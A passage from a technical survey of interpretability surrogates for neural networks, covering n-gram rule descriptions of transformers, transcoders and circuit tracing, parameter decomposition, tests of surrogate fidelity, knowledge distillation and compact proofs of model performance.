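| Last few tokens, all kept | Longest match in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |

A slightly different measure of closeness raises the best results to 79 and 68 per cent, the figures in the paper's abstract.

In the first three rows, choosing among the 378 rules requires the transformer's answer, so the rules can't replace the transformer. The last two rows have the same rules available, but the last row selects a rule using only the text and the training data. Using the transformer's answer adds about 9 percentage points on both datasets. Only the last row describes a usable surrogate, and it agrees with the transformer on about half of the tokens.

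A larger set of rules also makes agreement easier. If the set contained a rule "always predict this word" for every word in the vocabulary, some rule would agree with the transformer every time. Nguyen discusses this problem and therefore reports how much the complete predictions differ. On average, the best rule put about 27 per cent of its probability on different tokens from the transformer on TinyStories, and about 39 per cent on Wikipedia. Adding wildcards lowered both numbers, so the extra rules did more than match the top token by chance.

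Nguyen says explicitly that the rules are descriptions, not explanations, because the method doesn't show why a particular rule fits. He did find a partial indication of when a rule will fit. He trained five copies of the TinyStories model on the same data in different orders. Where the copies' predictions agreed, they also tended to be close to some rule, even if the exact phrase was rare in the training data.

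### How n-gram behaviour changes with training and scale

During training, the TinyStories model's predictions first moved closer to those of the simplest rules. They later moved away from rules with up to four tokens, while still getting closer to those with six and seven. Model size had little effect on how often predictions matched the best rule. On TinyStories, the match was 77.9 per cent of tokens for models with 160 million and 420 million parameters, and 78.2 per cent for one with 1.4 billion, although the largest model predicted the stories better than the smallest. The method may partly explain this similarity, because selecting a new rule for every token can hide changes in how a model behaves.

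Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoid this by using one formula for all texts. They predict the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the word that actually comes next:

$$\log p(w)\approx\beta_0+\beta_1\log p_1(w)+\beta_2\log p_5(w)+\beta_3\,\text{sim}(w)$$

Here p₁ is the word's overall frequency, p₅ is its probability after the four preceding words according to n-gram counts, and sim measures how similar the word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it. For each saved version of a model, the four coefficients are the same for every word and text. The frequency term doesn't depend on context, and the n-gram term depends only on the four preceding words. The similarity term isn't local because it averages over the whole preceding context.

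They fitted this formula to 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which don't use standard attention. In every model, the coefficient for word frequency rose first, then fell while the coefficient for five-word sequences rose. After that, both changed only slowly. Models of all three designs trained on the same data in the same order gave very similar probabilities from about step 80, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on attention.

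At its best, the formula explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models had learned little more than which words are common. The fit then fell, most sharply for the largest models, but it never dropped below 50 per cent after the first steps of training. The results were almost the same on new sentences and with n-gram counts from a different collection of texts.

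Michaelov and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.5 with three terms and fixed coefficients, without using the model's answer to select anything. This is a substantial result, but the formula predicts only the probability of the word that actually followed at each position. It was not tested on whether its top-ranked word matches the model's. A model that gives common words high probabilities and rare words low ones will also fit the formula fairly well for that reason alone.

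The decline in larger models matters more for extracting a surrogate. As the formula fits the largest models less and less well, those models also begin to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Their advantage therefore probably comes largely from patterns that word frequencies, five-word sequences and average similarity can't express.

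## Replacing layers with sums of simpler parts

Multiplying out the weights of a language model works only up to the first MLP layer. One way to continue is to rewrite each layer as a sum of simple components and keep the layers in their original order. This gives a chain of sums rather than a single sum.

The components are local in a different sense from the terms in earlier sections. They depend on a few *directions* in the residual stream (weighted totals of the stream's numbers). In a late layer, one direction can depend on every token in the text, so a chain of sums has no fixed order in the tokens.

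### A hidden layer before any rewriting

An MLP layer with H hidden units computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\phi(e_h\cdot x)\,d_h$$

where x is the residual stream at one position, φ is the activation function, e_h holds the weights into unit h, and d_h is the list of numbers that the unit adds to the output. Each term depends on x only through the single number e_h·x, so it is a function of one direction. In GPT-2 small, x has 768 numbers and the layer has 3,072 units. The layer is thus an exact sum of 3,072 one-direction functions before anyone extracts anything.

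This sum is hard to read because almost every unit contributes to it on every token, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is spread over many units. A new sum improves on this one only if fewer terms are active at once or each term has a clearer meaning.

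### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The two most common replacements have the same form, ŷ = Σ zₕdₕ, with many more terms than the layer has units but only a few nonzero zₕ on any token. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, set out the difference between them:

$$\text{sparse autoencoder: } z=S(E^{\top}y)\qquad\qquad \text{transcoder: } z=S(E^{\top}x)$$

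Here y is the layer's true output, E is a matrix of learned weights, and S sets most of the numbers to zero. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the layer's output from that same output, so it doesn't show how the layer computed it. A transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input, so it can take the layer's place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

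S determines whether each term of a transcoder depends on only one direction. JumpReLU keeps every number above a fixed threshold, so each term depends only on its own direction. TopK keeps the K largest numbers, so each term depends on all the directions. For example, if the scores are 5, 4 and 3 and K is 2, TopK sets the third score to zero, but it would keep that score if the second fell to 2.

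Sparsity also has drawbacks. Oldfield and colleagues' transcoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 terms and 37.7 million parameters, eight times as many as the layer they replace. With 32 active terms, the output must be a combination of 32 fixed vectors, while the original layer can combine 3,072.

### A replacement model for a whole network

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a language model at once. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose components they call features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

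$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},\qquad a^{\ell'}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}x^{\ell'}\big)$$

The replacement model is the original network with ŷ in place of every MLP output. The attention layers stay as they were.

The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active, and an error of 21.7 per cent. If these errors are shares of the squared output, as is usual, a typical error for the 18-layer model would be about a third as long as the output, because the square root of 0.115 is 0.34.

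The 18-layer replacement model and the original ranked the same token first on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts on which the original was right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement on ordinary text could be higher or lower, because leaving out confident predictions probably lowers the figure and leaving out mistakes probably raises it.

To study a single prompt, the researchers build a *local replacement model* that gives exactly the same output as the original. For each MLP, they add a constant equal to the true output minus the reconstruction, which their diagrams show as an *error node*. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the same correction. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for this prompt, so the total input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions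 from tokens, earlier features and error nodes.

The local model's output matches the network's exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and two features supply 3 and 1, which leaves an error node of 1. If a change to the text removes the first feature, the local model keeps the error at 1 and predicts an output of 2. But the network also computed that unexplained 1 from the text, so it may change too. In one extreme case, a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

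Holding the attention weights fixed hides other steps. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the diagram shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the logit of "Sally". It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that the model found the name by matching the final "Aunt" with the earlier one.

The method works better when the main steps happen in the MLP layers. For additions such as 36 + 59, Haiku has features that are active when the last digits are 6 and 9, and these make answers ending in 5 more likely. These connections between features appear directly in the replacement model's weights, so they apply to many additions and not just to one prompt. Outside narrow tasks like this, most of these general connections were hard to interpret.

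Cross-layer features can also shorten a chain that the original network uses. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the path with ordinary transcoders ran through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter path is much easier to read, but if the original network builds up the signal over seven layers, the replacement computes the same output in a different way.

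### How a small error grows

Suppose every replaced layer adds an error of size ε, and every later layer multiplies the existing error by a. After L layers the error can reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{L-1})$$

For an error of 5 per cent per layer and 12 layers, this gives:

| Factor per layer | Error after 12 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 1.2 | 198% |

These figures are worst cases, in which all the errors point the same way. If the errors point in unrelated directions and the factor is 1, the total is only about 17 per cent. In a full replacement model, however, each transcoder's own error may also be larger, because the transcoders were trained on the original network's residual streams and receive slightly inaccurate ones after the first replaced layer.

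Ameisen and colleagues tested how errors spread by making the same change to a feature in the local replacement model and in the original network. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, and they were much larger in the size of the effects than in their direction.

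Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the residual stream at one layer of Llama-3-8B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and tracked the error through the later layers. When they made the replacement at layer 4 or 8, the error grew sharply within one or two layers. When they made it at layers 24 to 30, the error started small and hardly grew. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 small, so early layers aren't always the worst place for a replacement.

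### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

The purpose of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiment was a mathematical guarantee. They bound R(M), the original model's average prediction loss on new text from the same source, by going through the reconstruction:

$$R(M)\;\le\;R(\text{patched model})+\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}+\Delta\,\eta$$

The patched model uses the reconstruction, limited to autoencoder features that appeared in a separate set of calibration texts. The second term is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with an unrestricted reconstruction. In the last term, η is the share of new texts that need a feature outside the calibration set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate adds an allowance for measuring these quantities on a limited sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the certificate as informative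 if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

By this standard, they obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with about 2,000 to 5,000 test sequences. The table shows the results for different layers of Llama-3-8B, in bits per token. The original model's loss is 5.29, and uniform guessing would give 16.97.

| Replaced layer | Loss of patched model | Same top token as the original | Bound without the sampling allowance |
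|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67% | 7.17 |

Measuring the original's loss directly gives a much tighter bound. Bounding it through the patched model is useful only as a test of the autoencoder, and the test is easy to pass. When the reconstruction makes predictions worse, the bound counts the damage twice, once in the patched model's loss and once in the second term. Even so, without the last term, the bound for Llama would stay below 16.97 as long as the reconstruction added less than about 5.8 bits, which is more than the original's entire loss. At layer 16 the reconstruction adds 5.4 bits and the last term adds another 0.9, just enough to push the bound over 16.97. At layer 20 the patched model disagrees with the original on almost two thirds of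 the tokens, yet the certificate is still informative.

A failed certificate is a more useful warning, though part of the failure may come from the test, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the TopK rule to all the autoencoders, including any that hadn't been trained with it. The certificate also covers only prediction loss, so even a good one doesn't show that the features have a clear meaning.

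### Mixture of Decoders

One way to reduce the error is to use larger components. In Oldfield and colleagues' Mixture of Decoders, each component is a whole linear map instead of a single list of numbers:

$$\hat y=\sum_{n}a_n(x)\,W_n^{\top}z(x),\qquad W_n=D\,\text{diag}(c_n)$$

Only K of the weights aₙ are nonzero, but z contains all 3,072 hidden units of a layer like GPT-2's. Separate matrices for the 21,490 components would contain about 51 billion numbers. The components therefore share one matrix D, and component n only multiplies the entries of D's output by its own factors cₙ. If D's output is (4, 2) and the factors are (0.5, 3), the component's output is (2, 6). The complete layer has as many parameters as the transcoder.

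Oldfield and colleagues replaced layers in four language models of up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the Mixture of Decoders preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did, and at the smallest values of K its reconstruction error was up to ten times lower.

They also tested whether a model still generates the same text after one layer is replaced. They gave the original model the first four words of 512 snippets of web text and had it generate 32 more tokens for each. They then repeated this with the replaced layer and counted how many continuations were still identical after each number of words. In both models tested, Pythia-410m and GPT-2 small, the Mixture of Decoders kept far more continuations identical than transcoders or sparse autoencoders did. For example, the original Pythia model continued "There are times when" with text recommending a break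 from the daily routine. The model with the Mixture of Decoders generated the same words, while the model with a sparse autoencoder generated text about being in the air. The test is strict because one different token usually changes everything after it. Even if each token had a 98 per cent chance of matching, only about half of the continuations would match for all 32 tokens.

The comparison at equal K favours the Mixture of Decoders, since 32 of its components can do much more than 32 transcoder features. In principle, a single component could reconstruct the layer perfectly and explain nothing, if z and D copied the original layer and the component was always active with all its factors equal to 1. The trained layers did learn a shared component that performs a common base transformation. But Oldfield and colleagues could also train layers without one, with slightly worse performance,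 and individual components predicted things such as the topic of a news article about as well as transcoder features did. So the components do specialise, although the low reconstruction error alone would not have shown this.

### Bilinear layers

Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply two weighted totals after applying an activation function ψ to one of them: ψ(g_h·x)(e_h·x). Without ψ, the layer is *bilinear*, and each number in its output has an exact form that we can read off the weights:

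$$y_k=\sum_h d_{hk}\,(g_h\cdot x)(e_h\cdot x)=x^{\top}B_k\,x=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The first sum has one product per hidden unit. Collecting the coefficients in a symmetric matrix B_k gives main effects and pair terms in the entries of x, as expanding a squaring unit did. The last step diagonalises B_k, which replaces the products with squares along perpendicular directions vᵢ. With 768 inputs there are at most 768 squares. The earlier rewriting of x₁x₂ as a difference of two squares was the same step applied to a single product.

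A term's contribution depends on the input as well as on λᵢ, so even when only a few of the λᵢ are large, the other terms may matter. A term with a λ of 0.01 contributes 9 when v·x is 30, while one with a λ of 2 contributes only 2 when v·x is 1. Choosing which terms to drop therefore requires a reference distribution over inputs, which the full sum doesn't need.

Each output also has its own matrix and directions, so a layer with 768 outputs can need 768 different sets of directions. The order stays low for only one layer, because each further bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, which can reach 4,096 after 12 layers.

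The main drawback of the exact form is that the layer can't have an activation function. Without one, a unit can't stay at zero over a whole region of inputs, and x and −x give the same output unless the layer has bias terms or a skip connection. Most existing networks have an activation function in these layers, so the exact form doesn't apply to them. The alternatives are to train a new network with bilinear layers or to fit a bilinear layer to an existing one, which only approximates the original.

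### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's own nonlinearities and splits its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version, which writes the network's full weight vector as a sum of components, chosen so that on any one input we can remove all but a few without changing the output. The output must also stay the same when we remove any subset of those components, or remove them only partially. Otherwise, two components that add 3 and −3 to the same total would both seem unnecessary, because removing them together changes nothing.

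In this version, each component is as large as the whole network, which makes the method expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix separately into smaller parts:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each part measures the input along one direction, v_c, and adds a multiple of u_c to the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, and the training removes random amounts of the unnecessary parts to check that the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also searches for the most damaging removals.

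They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The last column of the table shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
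| Unnecessary parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts that the method marks as necessary give a working language model, but one no better than the original was after about an eighth of its training. Removing certain combinations of the parts it marks as unnecessary also damages the model. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable.

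With each method's usual training, the weight decomposition preserved predictions better than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared with matched training objectives. The methods differed more clearly in how they used extra components. The transcoders used nearly all of them, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones, while the weight decomposition stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 parts across an eightfold range in the number allowed.

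The method also covers attention, which circuit tracing holds fixed. It writes an attention score as a sum over pairs of parts, where each pair has one part from the matrix for the current token and one from the matrix for earlier tokens. In the second layer, a single pair accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens across several heads. The rules for attention features in the previous section, by contrast, describe one head at a time.

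### Why an exact sum of weights can still be long

Any matrix is an exact sum of matrices with a single nonzero entry, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one could also call the whole network a single component. Neither sum explains anything, because an explanation depends on how few parts each input needs and how simple those parts are.

Splitting a network's weights into a sum of parts doesn't split its function into a sum of the parts' functions. If two parts contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU unit's total, the unit outputs 1. Applying the ReLU to each part separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The parts interact at every nonlinear step, so we can't describe the network by studying each one alone.

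The full list of parts also contains about as many numbers as the original weights. The 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed contain about 28 million numbers. Each part takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 parts contain between 15 and 38 million. The 205 parts for one token contain less than 0.8 million, but this saving applies only to that token.

Which parts a token needs can depend on the whole text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes this explicit by writing a layer's output at position t as

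$$\hat y_t=\sum_c g_{t,c}(X)\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

where X contains the layer's inputs at every position and g is the estimated importance. The parts themselves are fixed, but their weights in the sum change with the text, as they do in the Sum-of-Parts image classifier. A description of the whole network therefore needs all 10,000 parts and a rule for when each one matters, and so far that rule is another neural network.

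## Checking where the surrogate departs from the network

Anyone who can query a network can check a surrogate against it without true labels, because the surrogate is meant to match the network's outputs. The hard part is choosing the inputs, since an average over typical inputs can hide the ones on which the two models differ most.

### A jump on one input in a thousand

Suppose a network computes f = g + 3J, where g is additive with mean 0 and variance 1, and J is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. For example, J might be 1 only when ten particular yes-or-no columns all contain "yes". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume J is unrelated to g and low-order terms can't express any part of J.

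The best additive surrogate is then g + 0.003, where 0.003 is the average of 3J. The variance of 3J is 9 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.009, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{0.009}{1.009}\approx0.991$$

The surrogate's error is 0.003 on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and almost 3 on the remaining one. None of its curves shows any sign of the jump.

The surrogate looks just as good on other common measures. The table assumes that f is the logit of a yes-or-no decision and that g follows a bell curve. The divergence is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the network's probability for each answer and q is the surrogate's.

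| Measure | Value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.991 | Whether the error comes from a few large mistakes or many small ones |
| Average divergence | 0.0005 | Large logit errors where both models are nearly certain |
| Top-answer agreement | 99.8% | Confidence, and the order of all answers below the first |
| Rank correlation | 0.998 | Any distortion that preserves the order, such as doubling every output |
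| Largest error | 3.0 if the test includes a jump, otherwise 0.003 | How often such errors occur |

The divergence depends on the logit's value before the jump. If the jump raises the logit from −2 to 1, the probability of "yes" goes from 12 to 73 per cent and the divergence on that input is 1.0. If it raises the logit from 3 to 6, the probability goes from 95 to 99.8 per cent and the divergence is only 0.04.

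Looking through the inputs on which the surrogate and the network give different top answers doesn't help much either, because the jump causes only 5 of the roughly 17 disagreements in every 10,000 inputs. The other 12 are near ties in which the surrogate's extra 0.003 changes the top answer.

### Five tests for any surrogate

1. Draw new inputs from the reference distribution that played no part in choosing or fitting the terms. Compute R² and look at the largest errors. In the example, 1,000 inputs have a 37 per cent chance of containing no jump, and R² then comes out at almost exactly 1. With 3,000 inputs the chance is 5 per cent.

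2. Draw inputs from a shifted distribution that the network might meet in use, such as later dates, another region or longer texts. Keep the surrogate as it is. The pairwise surrogates for protein models showed how much the choice of distribution can matter.

3. Compute R² separately within each subgroup, and draw extra members of the rare ones. Suppose the network's outputs average 0 for half of the customers and 10 for the other half, with a variance of 1 within each half. A surrogate that outputs only the average for each half has an overall R² of 0.96, but an R² of 0 within both halves.

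4. Search for the inputs on which the two models disagree most. Start from many real inputs, change one part at a time, and keep each change that increases the difference and leaves the input realistic.

5. Change one part of an input and compare the change in the network's output with the change in the surrogate's.

The search in the fourth test works well for errors that grow gradually. For the ten-column jump it is no better than random sampling, because the error does not grow until all ten values are "yes". With access to the weights, one can instead search for inputs that raise the totals inside inactive ReLU units. If a single unit computes the jump, its total rises with every "yes" even while its output is still zero.

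The fifth test can fail even when R² is high. Suppose the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an R² of 0.99. If changing a column typically moves the network's output up or down by 0.1, and the surrogate's errors before and after the change are independent, its error on the change is typically 0.14. This is larger than the change, and the R² for the changes is −1. Some tests should also change two parts at once, because if either of two columns is enough for a loan approval, changing only one has no effect.

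### Fidelity depends on the size of the region

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a linear surrogate around one input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that such surrogates matched the model much less well in small circles around the input than in large ones, because they followed the overall boundary between the classes instead of its local direction. When the researchers fitted the surrogate around the nearest point on the boundary, its average local fidelity on credit data rose from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

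A surrogate's terms can also change with the region it describes. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, which is the size of that region. In one of their examples, an input's coefficient changed from positive to negative as the region shrank. Someone who sees the coefficient without the region can't tell how the model responds to that input.

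A surrogate's error can vary greatly with the width of the region. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, fitted and tested surrogates in regions of six widths. For one classifier of wines, LIME's average error was 0.009 in the narrowest region and 0.848 in the widest. The second figure is worse than always predicting 0.5, which would give an error of at most 0.5 because the outputs are probabilities. A more flexible surrogate, made of joined straight lines, had errors between 0.003 and 0.245. Low errors in narrow regions are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem, because the model's output may hardly vary there, which R² takes into account.

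### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) applied the second test to small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their simplified models aren't sums of local functions, but the results are a warning against trusting any surrogate checked only on familiar inputs.

In the main experiment, a two-layer transformer read sequences containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep in training, and predicted which closing bracket came next. The researchers then simplified the second attention layer in three ways. They reduced the numbers that determine attention to a few directions, replaced these numbers with the nearest of a few typical values (clusters), or gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

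| Test sequences | Accuracy of original | Match with a few directions or clusters | Match with all attention on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | perfect | close | close |
| New arrangements | nearly perfect | worse | close |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | worse | worse |

With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar sequences but deviated considerably on new ones. The four directions preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was enough for the familiar sequences, but lost some of the finer differences in depth.

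Friedman and colleagues computed the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences, so including more deeply nested sequences might have helped. But the simplification that puts all the attention on one token uses no data, and it also departed from the original network on deeper nesting. It was slightly more accurate than the original there, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy.

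The researchers also trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model had predicted correctly. Predictions stayed the same consistently less often in the unfamiliar languages. The worst case was a head that helps to repeat words from earlier in the code. When they kept 16 of its 64 directions, the prediction for repeated words stayed the same 75 per cent of the time in Java, and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

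The 75 per cent figure was already a warning on familiar data, but it is visible only when the results are broken down by type of character. Friedman and colleagues mention a similar result for image classifiers, where removing weights did the most harm on a subset of images that people also find hard to classify.

Java functions with deeper nesting, however, showed no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. In a separate task that turns instructions into commands, the surrogate matched the network no worse on instructions that used a verb in a new way, but slightly worse on longer sequences. A surrogate that matches the network under one kind of shift may therefore not match it under another.

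### Fidelity against accuracy

A surrogate that passes these tests may still be wrong about the world, and the opposite can happen too. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate explained 92 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions, but it predicted the actual costs worse than a linear model trained on those costs:

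| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over the linear model fitted to the actual costs comes from the part of the network's function that the surrogate misses. It is not surprising that the surrogate, which is also linear, did worse than that model, because given enough data, no linear function has a lower squared error on those costs than the least-squares fit.

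The size of the gap is harder to explain. For least-squares fits scored on one large sample, the gap between the two linear models equals the part of the network's squared error that a linear correction would remove. The gap is 0.11 and the network's total error is 0.13, so a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network shouldn't make errors this easy to correct, so the gap may come from this network's training or from chance in the test sample. It could be much smaller for other networks.

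A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80 per cent of incomes, then tested both the network and its surrogate on the full range.

| Incomes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was about the same for middle and high incomes, but the surrogate was clearly worse than the network in one group and better in the other. For low incomes, fidelity fell by more than half, but the surrogate predicted actual prices slightly better than it did in the middle group. Someone deciding whether to replace the network with the surrogate needs to measure both fidelity and accuracy.

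### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A surrogate can fit badly even when it is complex enough to match the network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled networks into students with exactly the same architecture. Copying the teacher's weights would have given a perfect match, so the students' poor fit was not due to a lack of capacity.

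On handwritten digits, with enough images, the student gave the same top answer as its teacher on over 99 per cent of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80 per cent even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it was not copying the teacher exactly. Its accuracy fell as agreement rose.

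The researchers then looked for the cause. They got similar results with other network designs, larger images, a text task, more varied training images, and images that the teacher had not been trained on. The best of these methods reached 86 per cent agreement when the teacher was a group of five networks.

Stanton and colleagues blame optimisation for the student's failure to match its teacher, and their clearest evidence comes from the images used for the distillation itself. A smaller student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79 per cent of these images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to 25 per cent of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still ended up far from the teacher, but with 37.5 per cent it reached nearly 100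 per cent agreement. A perfect solution therefore existed, but training from an ordinary random start led to a worse one.

Many of the surrogates in earlier sections avoid this problem. If the terms are table entries or fixed polynomials, minimising the squared error cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so poor fidelity points to missing terms or too little data. A surrogate whose terms are neural networks can get stuck. Comparing its fidelity on the fitting inputs and on new ones helps to find the cause. If it fits only the new inputs badly, it needs more data, and if it fits both badly, it needs more terms or better optimisation.

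*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distilling language models made students' responses more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this similarity had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with the students' performance. The similarity scores compare the wording and meaning of whole responses, so a student could score well and still reach a different final answer from its teacher's.

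### Two controls

A fidelity score needs a baseline, because two models trained on the same task agree on many inputs just by both being right often. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent classifiers with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60 per cent of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70 per cent, although none was distilled from another.

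One control is a model of the same form as the surrogate, trained on the true labels. If the surrogate has an R² of 0.92 with the network and the label-trained model has an R² of 0.90 with it, most of the surrogate's agreement comes from the data and is weak evidence about this particular network. Eshbaugh trained such a model but reports only how well it predicted the costs, not how closely it matched the network.

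The other control is a second network, trained on the same data from a different random seed. One distils it in the same way and compares both surrogates with the first network. Stanton and colleagues did this with their student networks and found that the second network's student often agreed with the first network nearly as well as the first network's own student did.

If both surrogates match the first network equally well, their terms describe what networks generally learn from these data. Such terms may be what a researcher looking for a scientific law wants, but they don't support a claim about how one network differs from another. For that claim, the terms should differ more between the two networks than between repeated fits to the same network.

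### What a proof guarantees

If we test 3,000 random inputs and find no large error, we can be 95 per cent confident that such errors affect fewer than about one input in a thousand, but we still know nothing for certain about any untested input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how an explanation of a network can lead to a guarantee that covers every possible input.

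Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number they attend to. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, so the researchers could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the true accuracy.

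| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 70.2% | 2 million |

The proof in the second row relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the network is right when any one of the smaller numbers fills all the remaining places, it is also right when those places hold a mix of them. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million. But the guarantee is weaker, because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything it doesn't cover.

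The proof in the last row also uses gauge freedom. Suppose we need the lowest value of a(x, y) + b(y, z) but can examine only two variables at a time. Adding the separate minima of the two terms gives a valid lower bound, but it can be far too low. For example, if a = 5y and b = −5y, where y is 0 or 1, the sum is always 0 but the separate minima add up to −5. Moving the main effect of y from b into a before taking the minima gives the correct answer. Without this step, the proven accuracy was only 35 per cent.

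Worst-case assumptions also limit the method. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices at once, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, much as worst-case errors can grow across replaced layers. The networks Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers or layer normalisation, and the task was artificial. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to another mathematical task and obtained bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks.

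The bounds also give a way to compare explanations, since a better one should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that shortening the proof tends to loosen the bound. A loose bound doesn't by itself show that an explanation is wrong, because a better proof might tighten it.

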